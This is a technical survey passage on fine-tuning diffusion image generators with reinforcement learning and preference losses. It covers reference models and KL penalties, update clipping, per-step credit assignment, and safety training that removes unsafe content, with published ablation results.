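Zhu and colleagues report their ablations as curves and sample images, and the results agree with their calculation. When the moving reference followed the policy too quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and erratic, and the images were reduced to plain text on flat backgrounds. A stronger anchor gave better images but slowed learning. Scaling the anchor by the reward recovered some of the speed with little visible harm to the images. Adding the adaptive anchor to DiffusionNFT, with GenEval as the reward, made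 blank white backgrounds less common and kept the reward high.

None of these tests measured variety, but He et al. did when they applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT. With no penalty, diversity fell from 21.8 to 11.8 in 400 steps. Most of that loss remained with a fixed reference (13.9) and with GARDO (14.6), even though GARDO includes a diversity bonus. Training was also slower with the fixed reference than with GARDO. With the fixed reference, the GenEval score reached 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, while GARDO reached 0.95 in 400.

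### Limiting each update

A policy can also drift because its individual updates are poorly controlled. *GRPO-Guard* showed that clipping in Flow-GRPO failed to restrain rising probabilities. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the ratio that clipping relies on.

Let D be the divergence between the old and new policies at one denoising step, which depends only on the distance between their means. The logarithm of the ratio for the image actually drawn is

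log ρ = −D + noise, where the noise has standard deviation √(2D)

When D is 0.02, the noise is ten times larger than the shift of −D, so samples are clipped largely at random. When D is 200, the shift is ten times larger than the noise and almost every ratio lies below 1, which would produce the pattern *GRPO-Guard* found.

Flow-DPPO uses D itself, which takes almost no extra computation because training already computes both means. It blocks an update when D exceeds a threshold and the update would move the policy further from the old one. It always allows updates that move the policy back, and training collapsed when Ping and colleagues removed this exception.

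They then measured the divergence between the finished model and the pretrained one. The table shows it in thousandths, for runs that used several rewards and for runs whose only reward was GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval.

| Method | FLUX.2, one reward | FLUX.2, several | SD 3.5, one reward | SD 3.5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.77 | 0.79 | 2.34 | 3.81 |
| GRPO-Guard | 1.07 | 1.01 | 2.05 | 3.33 |
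| Flow-DPPO | 0.17 | 0.49 | 1.16 | 2.49 |

Flow-DPPO drifted least in nine of ten comparisons, which included runs with guidance and with another sampler. It still learned at least as much as the other methods. When trained with several rewards on FLUX.2, it scored 57.7 on GenEval2, against 49.0 for GRPO-Guard and 46.8 for Flow-GRPO. On prompts unlike those used in training, its image-quality scores still rose and then fell, but they fell less than with the other methods.

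This is good evidence that badly controlled updates cause some of the drift that a KL penalty otherwise has to limit, but controlling the updates does not make the penalty redundant. The divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means, so 100 updates in the same direction, each reaching a limit of 10⁻⁶, produce a total divergence of 10⁻². Flow-DPPO's published objective still includes a term for divergence from the pretrained model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a limit of 10⁻⁷ on each update gave slower early progress than 10⁻⁵ but more stable training and a better final score.

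### The reference inside a preference loss

Training on preference pairs avoids the reward model and the repeated sampling. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual reasons for preferring it: reinforcement learning is unstable, takes a lot of compute, and optimises a stand-in for human preference that a policy can exploit. DPO, the standard method for text, measures how much more likely each output is under the policy than under the reference model, then compares the results for the preferred and rejected outputs.

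For a finished image, neither probability is available. Wallace, Dang and colleagues found a way round this in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO. The derivation has four steps:

1. Replace each image with a whole denoising path. The log-ratio between policy and reference then becomes a sum of log-ratios over the T steps.
2. The dataset contains images but not the paths behind them, and the paths the policy would have taken to a given image are also intractable. Use noised copies of the image instead, as in ordinary diffusion training.
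3. The sum over steps is T times the average over a random step. The function −log σ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Training can therefore minimise an upper bound on the loss, using one random step for each pair.
4. At a single step, replace each log-probability with the model's squared error in predicting the added noise.

Write e(x) for the policy's error on a noised image and e_ref(x) for the reference's error on the same noised image. The loss is

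−log σ( β · T · λ_t · [ (e_ref(x_w) − e(x_w)) − (e_ref(x_l) − e(x_l)) ] )

where x_w is the preferred image, x_l the rejected one, and λ_t a weight for the step that most teams hold constant. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) follows the same route from the path loss through Jensen's bound to denoising errors.

Subtracting the reference model's error corrects for some images being harder to denoise than others, regardless of which ones people prefer. The reference doesn't serve this purpose in reinforcement learning. But subtracting its error can also hide a failure. Suppose the reference's error is 0.30 on a preferred image and 0.20 on the rejected one, and training changes the policy's errors to 0.28 and 0.21. The loss falls because the difference between the two errors has shifted by 0.03 in favor of the preferred image. But the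 policy still denoises the rejected image better, which suggests it is still more likely to produce images like the rejected one.

### Moving the reference in pair training

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) varied the reference model while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 900,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human choices between generated images. Five reward models compared each trained model's images with the original model's. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

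| Change to Diffusion-DPO | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| None (fixed reference, β = 5,000) | 69.4 |
| β lowered to 1,000 | 69.5 |
| Learning rate raised fivefold | 24.4 |
| Reference updated, then frozen at a set distance from the original | 76.8 |

Copying the policy into the reference every 32 steps, with no limit on how far the reference could drift from the pretrained model, ruined the images. Kang and colleagues therefore estimated the reference's divergence from the pretrained model and stopped updating it once the estimate passed a threshold. With that limit, updating the reference beat keeping it fixed at all three update intervals they tried. In a version that also rebalanced the denoising steps, resetting the reference to the pretrained model at the threshold scored only 69.6, against 78.8 for freezing it there.

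Lowering β to loosen the tie to the reference model had almost no effect. Updating the reference works differently because it resets the margin to zero. The loss pushes less on a pair as the margin in favor of the preferred image grows. When the quantity inside σ reaches 3, the push is about a tenth of what it was at zero, and each update restores it.

The ablation covers more than GARDO's because it tests the update and the limit on that update separately, and both matter. However, all the judges were reward models, and none measured variety. Kang and colleagues also checked how often each policy's implicit reward, its improvement over the reference, was higher for the preferred image in 5,000 new pairs. This happened in 48% of pairs for the public Diffusion-DPO model, no better than chance, and 60% for their full method.

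### Removing the reference

Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, call the hidden failure "reference mismatch". It arises when the preferred images look very different from what the reference normally produces, for example when they are all cartoons or pixel art. Their method, MaPO, has no reference policy:

loss = e(x_w) − β · log σ( T · [φ(x_w) − φ(x_l)] ), with φ(x) = e(x)/(exp(e(x)) − 1)

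The score φ falls as the denoising error rises. The first term is ordinary training on the preferred image, and the second rewards the policy for denoising that image better than the rejected one in absolute terms. In the example above, φ is about 0.87 for the preferred image and 0.90 for the rejected one, so MaPO still pushes the policy to favor the preferred image, while Diffusion-DPO already counts the pair as a success. Without a reference model, however, nothing corrects for some images being harder to denoise than others.

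To test this, Hong, Paul and colleagues made 1,000 pairs in which the preferred image was a cartoon and the rejected one was realistic, and another set with pixel art. They trained SDXL on each set with MaPO and with Diffusion-DPO, then generated images from 100 new prompts. GPT-4o preferred MaPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's more than 73% of the time for cartoons and almost always for pixel art. Lowering Diffusion-DPO's β from 2,500 to as low as 50 did not produce a convincing cartoon style.

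The same experiment shows a drawback of that flexibility. The model trained with MaPO drew a cartoon even when the prompt asked for "cinematic composition". That was the aim of the test, but a user of a general image generator would consider it a lost ability. MaPO has no term that preserves styles missing from the preferred images.

Removing the reference model saves memory and time. On SDXL, peak memory use, excluding the model itself, fell by 17.5% and training time fell by 14.5%. The largest batch that fit on one GPU rose from 4 pairs to 16.

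Evidence on general image quality is mixed. After training on Pick-a-Pic, MaPO ranked 7th of 25 models in a public vote, while Diffusion-DPO ranked 20th and the original SDXL 18th. Kang and colleagues used their five judges to compare the published versions of both models with the original SDXL. Diffusion-DPO won 65.1% of its comparisons and MaPO 60.2%. MaPO beat Diffusion-DPO only on the aesthetic predictor, and it was level with the original SDXL on CLIP, which measures agreement with the prompt. The whole form of MaPO's loss also differs from Diffusion-DPO's, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the reference model.

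An even simpler reference-free method is to fine-tune on the preferred images and ignore the rejected ones. In Kang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, this won 76.8% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 69.4% for Diffusion-DPO. On the stronger SDXL, Hong, Paul and colleagues found that the same method lowered all three of their quality scores. HPSv2.1 fell from 30.0 to 29.6, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 31.1. This is probably because the training data, Pick-a-Pic, includes images from SDXL variants, which are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own images but show little that SDXL couldn't already do.

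## Image generators without a critic: giving credit to single denoising steps

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO have no critic. They assign the finished image's advantage to every denoising step, just as GRPO for text gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This looks riskier for images because early steps settle the layout and late steps fill in the texture, and an image can have a good layout but poor texture, or the reverse.

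### One advantage for every step

Suppose the average reward for a prompt's images is 0.6. In one image, an early step gets the layout right. From there, late steps produce a good texture 80% of the time, for a reward of 0.9, and spoil it 20% of the time, for a reward of 0.4, so the expected reward is now 0.8. In this image, a late step spoils the texture, and the reward is 0.4. GRPO gives both steps an advantage of −0.2 (before it divides by the standard deviation), so training makes the correct layout less likely. Step-by-step credit would be +0.2 for the early step, which raised the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.8, and −0.4 for the late step, which lowered it to 0.4.

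Over many images, however, the error averages out. The same layout leads to a reward of 0.9 four times in five and gets +0.3, and otherwise it gets −0.2. Its average advantage is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.2, which is the credit it deserves. Apart from distortions due to clipping and normalisation, uniform credit pushes the policy in the right direction on average, but it adds noise because luck in the late steps affects the credit given to the early ones. In theory, this noise should slow learning without changing what the policy finally learns, unless it is strong enough to destabilise training.

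Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain why the steps do different work. Natural images have most of their energy in broad shapes, whereas the added noise is equally strong at every scale. For detail of spatial frequency k, the ratio of signal to noise at time t is

((1 − t)/t)² · 1/|k|^α

where α is positive. The first factor is 1/81 at t = 0.9 and 81 at t = 0.1. Broad shapes, which have a low k, therefore emerge from the noise first, and fine texture appears only near the end.

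Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, estimated how often uniform credit is wrong. They compared the individual denoising steps behind pairs of FLUX images for 400 prompts, using a preference model that can judge noisy images. The better step belonged to the worse final image 37% of the time, and the worse step belonged to the better image 44% of the time. They describe this as about half of all steps, though the figures are closer to 40%. The preference model's judgments are also doubtful, since FLUX trained on its step-by-step scores reached 0.348 on HPSv2, compared with 0.365 for ordinary DanceGRPO.

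### A group average as the baseline

A group average works well as a baseline for the whole image because it estimates the expected reward at the start of denoising. Estimating the expected reward halfway through by averaging would require finishing the same half-denoised image many times. TempFlow-GRPO and Granular-GRPO branch in this way, but according to Savani and colleagues, the number of network passes then grows with the square of the number of steps.

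Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, tested how much a better whole-image baseline helps. Their method, LOOP, combines PPO's clipping with the leave-one-out baseline of RLOO. The paper describes it as a form of PPO, but it has no critic, and every step gets the same advantage. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 to match colours, shapes and textures to the right objects, and separately to raise an aesthetic score. These are average scores on new prompts:

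| Method | Images per prompt | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 1 | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 | 6.68 |
| LOOP | 2 | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 | 6.73 |
| LOOP | 3 | 0.752 | 0.622 | 0.735 | 7.12 |
| LOOP | 4 | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 | 7.71 |

The methods trained on equal numbers of prompts, so the method in the last row used four times as many images as DDPO. In a smaller test on the aesthetic task, Gupta and colleagues compared the leave-one-out baseline with DDPO's running mean for each prompt. Leave-one-out led to higher reward, and the gap grew during training. They suggest that the running mean becomes outdated because it includes rewards from older versions of the policy.

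LOOP also leaves out the KL penalty. Gupta and colleagues justify this partly by citing Black and colleagues, whose comparison of DDPO with DPOK did not isolate the penalty's effect.

### Training a critic on half-denoised images

A critic could supply the missing estimate for each step, but it has to evaluate images that are still mostly noise. A reward model could instead score a prediction of the finished image, but early predictions are blurry and reward models are trained on clear images. The prediction is also an average over possible outcomes, so its score can differ from the expected reward. If a noisy image could equally well become a red ball or a blue one, the predicted ball is purple. A reward of 1 for red balls and 0 for other colors gives the purple ball 0, although the expected reward is 0.5.

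*Score as Action* (2025) deals with this by adding a learned correction to the score of the predicted image. It fits the correction by regression on the rewards of finished images, because other ways of learning a value function involve second derivatives that are hard to optimise.

*VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains the whole value function by regression. It first generates images with the original model and teaches the critic to predict each final reward from the intermediate states. It then passes the critic's gradient back into the diffusion model at every step, with a penalty on the squared distance from the original model's output. On new prompts it scored 0.359 on HPSv2, compared with 0.347 for a method that passes back the reward's own gradient. The main experiments did not include GRPO, so they don't show how much uniform credit hurts performance. Dai and colleagues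 acknowledge that the method depends on the critic's accuracy, may require training the critic in advance, and takes extra GPU memory. The critic also has to keep learning, because each update to the diffusion model changes the images it scores.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) directly compares training with a critic to GRPO. The critic starts as a copy of the diffusion model, which can already process noisy images, with small added layers that output one number. It works on latents, the generator's compressed representations of images, so nothing has to be decoded at each step. The table shows scores after 300 rounds of training with equal numbers of images per round. Each score was also the training reward.

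| Method | SD 1.5, GenEval | SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | SD 3.5, GenEval | SD 3.5, HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no guidance) | 0.156 | 0.173 | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| DDPO | 0.546 | 0.275 | Diverged | 0.225 |
| GRPO | 0.589 | 0.378 | 0.962 | 0.360 |
| PPO with the critic | 0.639 | 0.391 | 0.976 | 0.364 |

Training with a critic gave the best result in every comparison, but its lead over GRPO was small on the newer model. Better credit assignment may not explain the whole lead, because GRPO used groups of images for the same prompt, whereas the runs with a critic used one image per prompt and so covered more prompts. When Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on three rewards at once, training with a critic scored higher on GenEval (0.924 against 0.771) but lower on HPSv2.1 (0.313 against 0.339).

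A badly built critic gave worse results than GRPO, which uses no critic. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the GenEval score was 0.639 when the critic trained alone for 15 rounds before the policy started to change. Without those rounds it was 0.542, below GRPO's 0.589. Critics that used decoded images as input led to HPSv2.1 scores between 0.332 and 0.361, also below GRPO's, and took roughly three times as long to compute a value.

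Even the successful critic doesn't give the kind of credit described in the example. Liang and colleagues set λ to 1, so a step's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that step. The late step that spoils the texture correctly gets 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, but the early step that fixed the layout gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, the same as under GRPO. With this setting, the critic removes the effect of earlier luck from a step's advantage but not the effect of later luck. Robot policies that denoise their actions have a similar gap, because their critics usually score the finished action, not the steps that produced it (*DIA*, 2026).

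### Measuring what each step gained

Savani and colleagues credit each step directly without training a critic. Their method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, works as follows:

1. At each noisy image x_t, finish the image quickly without adding noise. A single jump to x_t − t · v is almost free, because sampling has already computed the velocity v, but it gives a blurry picture. The team uses five small steps instead.
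2. Score that picture with the ordinary reward model. Call the result r_t.
3. Credit the step from x_t to x_{t−1} with its gain, r_{t−1} − r_t.
4. Subtract the mean gain and divide by the standard deviation, both taken over all steps of all images in the group.

The gains along one path add up to the final reward minus the score predicted from the starting noise. All images in a group share that noise, so their totals differ only by their final rewards. If r_t itself were the reward, the policy could get credit for high predicted scores along the way even when the final image was poor.

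This amounts to PPO with λ = 0, with the score of a quickly finished image in place of the critic's prediction. Ahmadian and colleagues found that λ = 0 was the worst setting for text. It probably works better here because the generator can finish an image in five passes, and the reward model can then score that image directly. The estimate still has errors. For the noisy image that could become a red or a blue ball, the quick version shows one of them and scores 1 or 0, when the right value is 0.5.

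The ablations support some of these choices more than others. Gains are larger at early steps than at late ones, and normalising all steps together preserves that difference. Normalising each step separately slowed learning but led to a similar final reward. Using two, five or eight small steps to finish the image made little difference. Giving each step a share of later gains did not help, and neither did subtracting a running average of the gain at that step.

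With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method earned more reward per training round than Flow-GRPO in all four settings tested, and ended with a higher reward in three. Generating a batch took 1.8 to 3.8 times as long as with Flow-GRPO. Savani and colleagues report that training needed a half to a third as many rounds and finished 20% to 40% sooner overall. Those figures fit two of their three reward models. With the third, ImageReward, batches took 3.8 times as long to generate, which would cancel the time saved by running fewer rounds.

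### Grouping steps into chunks

Luo and colleagues, who first posted their method in October 2025, leave the credit uniform. They change clipping instead. Ordinary GRPO computes a separate ratio ρ between the new and old policies for each denoising step. Their method groups neighbouring steps into a chunk of n steps and gives them all one ratio:

ρ_chunk = (ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_n)^(1/n)

For example, suppose a chunk has two steps with ratios of 1.0002 and 0.9996, a positive advantage, and a clipping limit of 1.00005. Ordinary clipping blocks the first step's update and allows the second's. The chunk's ratio is 0.9999, which is below the limit, so both updates go through. Sharing one ratio evens out the weights within a chunk, but the correct layout and the spoiled texture still get the same negative advantage.

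By default, the method chooses the chunks by measuring how fast the latent changes from step to step, and it separates stretches where that rate rises from stretches where it falls. The ablation on FLUX used HPSv3 as the reward:

| Chunks | HPSv3 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.80 |
| Single steps (DanceGRPO) | 15.08 |
| Two steps each | 15.12 |
| Four steps each | 15.08 |
| Eight steps each | 15.17 |
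| All 16 steps together | 15.14 |
| Chosen from the rate of change | 15.24 |

Luo and colleagues say that chunks of denoising steps consistently beat single steps, but chunks of four steps did no better than single steps. Treating all the denoising steps as one chunk did slightly better than DanceGRPO. A single chunk cannot separate good steps from bad ones, so that improvement must have another cause. The best version gained 0.16 over DanceGRPO, which had gained 1.28 over the original model.

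In a study with 40 prompts, ten reviewers chose among three images, two of them chunked. They picked a chunked image 72.5% of the time, while random choices would have given 67%.

In a related experiment, training only on the noisiest chunk, which contains the earliest steps, raised the reward faster but became unstable after about 60 rounds. Sampling noisy chunks more often raised the HPSv3 score to 15.37 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.67, and some images lost objects or clothing that the prompt asked for.

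### Slower learning or worse images

Most of the evidence fits the prediction that uniform credit slows learning. Savani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore and then tested it on GenEval. Without guidance, uniform and stepwise credit both raised the score from 0.28 to 0.60. With guidance, uniform credit raised it from 0.63 to 0.68 and stepwise credit raised it to 0.71. When they trained on GenEval itself for 400 GPU-hours, stepwise credit reached 0.87. They cite a score of 0.72 for Flow-GRPO from its paper, but that was not its limit, since its finished model scored 0.95 with uniform credit.

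Sometimes the noise also made training diverge. With a reward that combined text accuracy and PickScore, Flow-GRPO diverged after about 500 steps, while the stepwise version kept improving. Flow-GRPO also diverged with rewards from UnifiedReward, a large vision-language model that rates images, unless the team changed how the sampler adds noise. Larger groups or a lower learning rate might have prevented the divergence, since both reduce the effect of noise.

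Better credit assignment does not protect qualities that the reward leaves out. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, even with their critic, the images became simpler and lost their backgrounds. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward or using a KL penalty delayed the problem but did not prevent it. They report that runs with and without the penalty looked similar once they reached similar rewards. This contradicts Flow-GRPO's ablation, in which the penalty preserved image quality at the same GenEval score. Flow-GRPO's evidence is stronger because it includes measurements, whereas Liang and colleagues describe what they saw.

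The effect of finer credit on variety is less clear, because the studies comparing it with uniform credit scored each image separately. Gupta and colleagues measured variety on four animal prompts. LOOP with four images per prompt produced more varied images and higher rewards than DDPO, but both methods give every step the same credit, so the difference can't be attributed to finer credit.

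## Removing unsafe content from image generators whose reference model is unsafe

In the systems described so far, the reference model had abilities worth keeping. When developers train an image generator to stop producing sexual, violent or hateful pictures, the reference model also has the tendency they want to remove. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, learned from images collected across the web, many of them objectionable. A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference, so it preserves the tendency to draw people naked along with the skill at drawing them.

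### What it costs to move away from an unsafe reference

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how hard it is to remove unsafe content that the reference produces. Suppose the reference produces unsafe images half the time on a set of unsafe prompts, and a safe image earns one point more than an unsafe one. With a penalty weight β of 0.5, the best policy still produces unsafe images 12% of the time. Reducing that to 1% takes a β of about 0.22, and no positive β eliminates unsafe images entirely. Lowering β also lets the model move further from the reference on harmless prompts, such as those about dogs and bicycles, where the reference didn't need correcting.

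Text models rarely have this problem to the same degree. Their reference policy has usually learned to follow instructions before reinforcement learning starts, and it can often refuse harmful requests. If it refuses 90% of them and developers want 99%, the change requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.07 nats. An image generator that returns a safe picture for only 1% of such requests needs at least 4.5 nats to reach 99%, about 60 times as much. An ordinary image generator also has no way to refuse, since it turns every prompt into a picture.

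A language model can still be vulnerable after preference training, even if its reference model already refuses unsafe requests. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO teaches language models to suppress or bypass harmful behaviour learned in pretraining but doesn't remove it, which helps explain why some adversarial prompts still work.

### AlignGuard: the same pair under two prompts

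*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also known as SafetyDPO, builds preference pairs without human labellers. A language model writes unsafe prompts covering 723 harmful concepts, then rewrites each one to remove the harmful part. The image generator makes an image from each version. This produced 23,690 pairs, about two-thirds of them for training.

The frozen original generator serves as the reference in the Diffusion-DPO loss, which AlignGuard applies twice to each pair:

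- Under the unsafe prompt, it prefers the safe image to the unsafe one. This teaches the policy to ignore the harmful part of a request.
- Under the safe prompt, it prefers the same safe image to the same unsafe one. This is the preservation term.

The second term preserves ability by using an image the original model generated for the same prompt as the preferred image, rather than by penalizing drift.

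Liu and colleagues trained a separate small set of added weights for each of seven categories, such as violence and hate, and then merged them. The table gives their ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured FID and CLIP score on ordinary photo captions. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better.

| Training | Unsafe images | FID | CLIP score |
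|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black image as the preferred output | 21% | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign over it | 16% | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe image, no preservation term | 16% | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Paired safe image and preservation term | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The preservation term improved all three measures, although the paper's text reverses the direction of the change in FID and CLIP. The improvement in safety is surprising because the term is meant to protect harmless outputs. One explanation is that the term also pushes the policy away from the unsafe image, under a second prompt. Removing the term therefore also removes some of the safety training, so the ablation can't separate the effect of preservation from that of the additional safety training.

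The black image and the warning sign imitate a language model's refusal, but neither worked as well as a paired safe image. A black image is unlike anything the reference model normally generates, and Hong, Paul and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO has difficulty with this kind of mismatch. Using the warning sign gave slightly better quality than using the paired safe image but left more than twice as many unsafe images.

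A low unsafe rate alone can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues used an earlier method, UCE, to erase all 723 concepts, only 2% of the generator's images were unsafe, but its FID rose to 245 because it had stopped working. AlignGuard also kept its outputs varied, as the average perceptual distance between pairs of them stayed at 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on SDXL.

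Using few added weights also limited drift. Quadrupling their rank, which sets how complex a change they can make, cut unsafe images from 7% to 3% but raised FID from 71.0 to 77.7. Training only a small adapter therefore limits drift separately from any penalty in the loss.

Given four sets of adversarial prompts, which look innocuous but lead to unsafe pictures, AlignGuard produced unsafe images 7% to 12% of the time, compared with 43% to 67% for the original model. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) later found in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that attacks on the Stable Diffusion 2.1 version of AlignGuard succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The two tests used different models, prompts and detectors, so their results don't contradict each other, but the robustness in the first test doesn't carry over everywhere.

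### Direct Unlearning Optimization: matching the reference only at pure noise

Rewriting a prompt often changes more than the unsafe part of the picture. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) edits the image instead. Its method, DUO, generates an unsafe picture, adds noise until only the coarse structure remains, and denoises it again while steering away from the unsafe concept. The two pictures share a setting and pose, and differ mainly in what DUO should remove. For nudity, 64 pairs were enough, and adding more brought no significant gain.

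DUO trains on these pairs with the Diffusion-DPO loss, using the original model as the reference. Park and colleagues found in early experiments that the KL constraint built into this loss was "insufficient" to preserve the model's other abilities. They don't explain why, but the loss suggests two reasons. First, it is computed only on the training pairs, so nothing in it keeps the policy from changing how it draws unrelated pictures. Second, the safe image always wins, which under the Bradley-Terry formula implies an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then never generates unsafe images, whatever the value of β. In practice, β determines how soon the training signal fades. At a β of 100, the policy can move about 20 times as far on a pair as at 2,000 before the signal weakens by the same amount.

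Diffusion-DPO can also make a model worse at generating the images it is supposed to favour. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Diffusion-SDPO* that training with this loss can raise the denoising error on both images in a pair. The loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, so a model can lower it by getting worse at the safe image and much worse at the unsafe one. Diffusion-SDPO weakens the push away from the rejected image whenever that push would harm the preferred one.

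Park and colleagues instead add a term that preserves the original model's output:

λ · ‖ε_ref(x_T) − ε(x_T)‖²

Here ε and ε_ref are the two models' noise predictions, x_T is pure noise, and λ sets the term's weight. DUO applies this penalty only at the first denoising step, where the input is pure noise and contains no picture yet. A partly denoised unsafe picture already contains the features DUO is trying to remove, so matching the reference there would preserve them. AlignGuard instead adds a term for harmless prompts.

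In the ablation, the extra term preserved much more of the original model's behaviour at a similar level of safety. The difference was greatest at low β, where ordinary pictures became unrecognisable without the term but stayed plausible with it. This is better evidence for a preservation term than AlignGuard's, because DUO's term includes no safety training. But Park and colleagues didn't compare it with matching the reference at every step, so they have an argument for using only pure noise but no experiment that tests it.

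DUO blocked close to 90% of attacks aimed at producing nudity, while preserving ordinary image generation about as well as the best earlier method. At a β of 250, FID on ordinary captions was 13.59, against 13.52 for the original model, and the CLIP score fell only from 30.95 to 30.84. Attackers who had the model's weights were harder to stop than those who could only write prompts. Park and colleagues recommend a β of 250 against attackers with the weights and 500 against those with only prompts, because a higher β ties the model more closely to the unsafe reference and leaves more for an attacker to recover.

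Violence was harder to remove. FID was 13.37 at a β of 1,000 but 18.28 at 500, so the lower setting, which was harmless when removing nudity, damaged ordinary pictures when removing violence. Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to violence being a more abstract concept. They also checked whether the model could still draw ketchup and strawberry jam, which resemble blood, and acknowledge that removing visual features can affect harmless things that look too much like the unsafe content.

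### SafeDiffusion-R1: harmless prompts without a fixed reference

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, which needs prompts and a reward but no image pairs. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts asking for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones about counting, colours and positions. The reward was the similarity between HPSv2's numerical representations of the image and the prompt. For unsafe prompts, they first shifted the prompt's representation in a "safe" direction, computed from a few phrases describing safe and explicit images. The model still received the original prompt but got a higher reward for images closer to a safe version of it.

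The objective includes a KL penalty, which Kumar and colleagues say prevents the model from forgetting its other abilities. However, the penalty measures divergence from the previous version of the policy, so it limits only the size of each update. This avoids keeping the model close to the unsafe reference, but it means the reward has to preserve quality.

It partly succeeded. The share of inappropriate images across seven categories fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, even though the unsafe training prompts covered only nudity. The GenEval score for composition rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, as expected after training on similar prompts. It also rose to 44.1% in a run with no harmless prompts, so the shifted reward seems to have preserved composition without them.

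FID on ordinary captions worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated pictures, which made the outputs differ from the real photographs FID compares them with. That may be right, but FID also rises when a model loses variety or drifts into one style. A run that kept the model close to the original on harmless prompts would have helped distinguish these explanations.

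The reward ablation is more informative. Kumar and colleagues trained one version only to avoid matching unsafe prompts. Its average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but its FID rose from 91 to 167 and its images lost their structure, since an image with no content fully satisfies this reward. The shifted reward produced an unsafe score of 0.002 and an FID of 99. As in AlignGuard, the policy did best when training gave it safe content to generate. The main safety tests used ordinary unsafe prompts, so they provide little evidence about resistance to deliberate attacks.

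*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small controller, with a critic, to decide during denoising how strongly to suppress unsafe features. If the controller does nothing, the image is identical to the original model's. The reward penalizes distance from the original model's next step, even on unsafe prompts, where the penalty discourages the suppression the controller is meant to provide. The design protects harmless outputs well, but anyone who has the generator's weights can run it without the controller. For this reason, AlignGuard recommends merging the safety training into the weights before release.

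### Damage that FID and CLIP scores miss

Most of these studies use FID and CLIP scores to show that harmless prompts still work. Yousaf and colleagues checked this with TIFA, a benchmark of roughly 25,000 questions about generated pictures, such as whether a bird's beak is yellow. AlignGuard lowered the TIFA score of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 79.1 to 75.9.

Yousaf and colleagues then improved an existing method, DES, which trains only the part of the generator that reads the prompt. DES uses supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but it also has to preserve an unsafe model's abilities. It already keeps the representation of each harmless prompt close to the original. They added one term to keep those representations from bunching together and another to preserve the similarities between prompts.

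| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Successful attacks | FID | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.6% | 17.23 | 76.3 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 71.6 |
| DES with the spread term | 1.1% | 15.74 | 74.5 |
| DES with the similarity term | 1.7% | 15.99 | 76.0 |
| DES with both | 1.2% | 15.93 | 75.4 |

DES scored better than the original model on FID but nearly five points worse on TIFA. The added terms recovered most of those points with almost no reduction in safety.

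The similarity term in the table is a modified version. A term that preserved the original similarities raised attack success from 1.1% to 4.3% in a smaller test, even though it covered only harmless prompts. Yousaf and colleagues conclude that relationships among harmless prompts carry traces of unsafe concepts, so they shift the representations towards the unsafe concept before comparing them. The evidence for this is thin, because changing how many similar prompts the modified term considers moved attack success between 1.1% and 4.1% with no clear pattern. That range is almost as wide as the effect they wanted to explain.

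### Whether to limit the penalty to harmless prompts

This change is sound because a KL penalty on unsafe prompts preserves the output that training is meant to remove. The penalty is still useful on harmless prompts, where the original model remains a good reference and the safety reward barely measures image quality. Dropping it there too would risk lowering image quality without improving safety.

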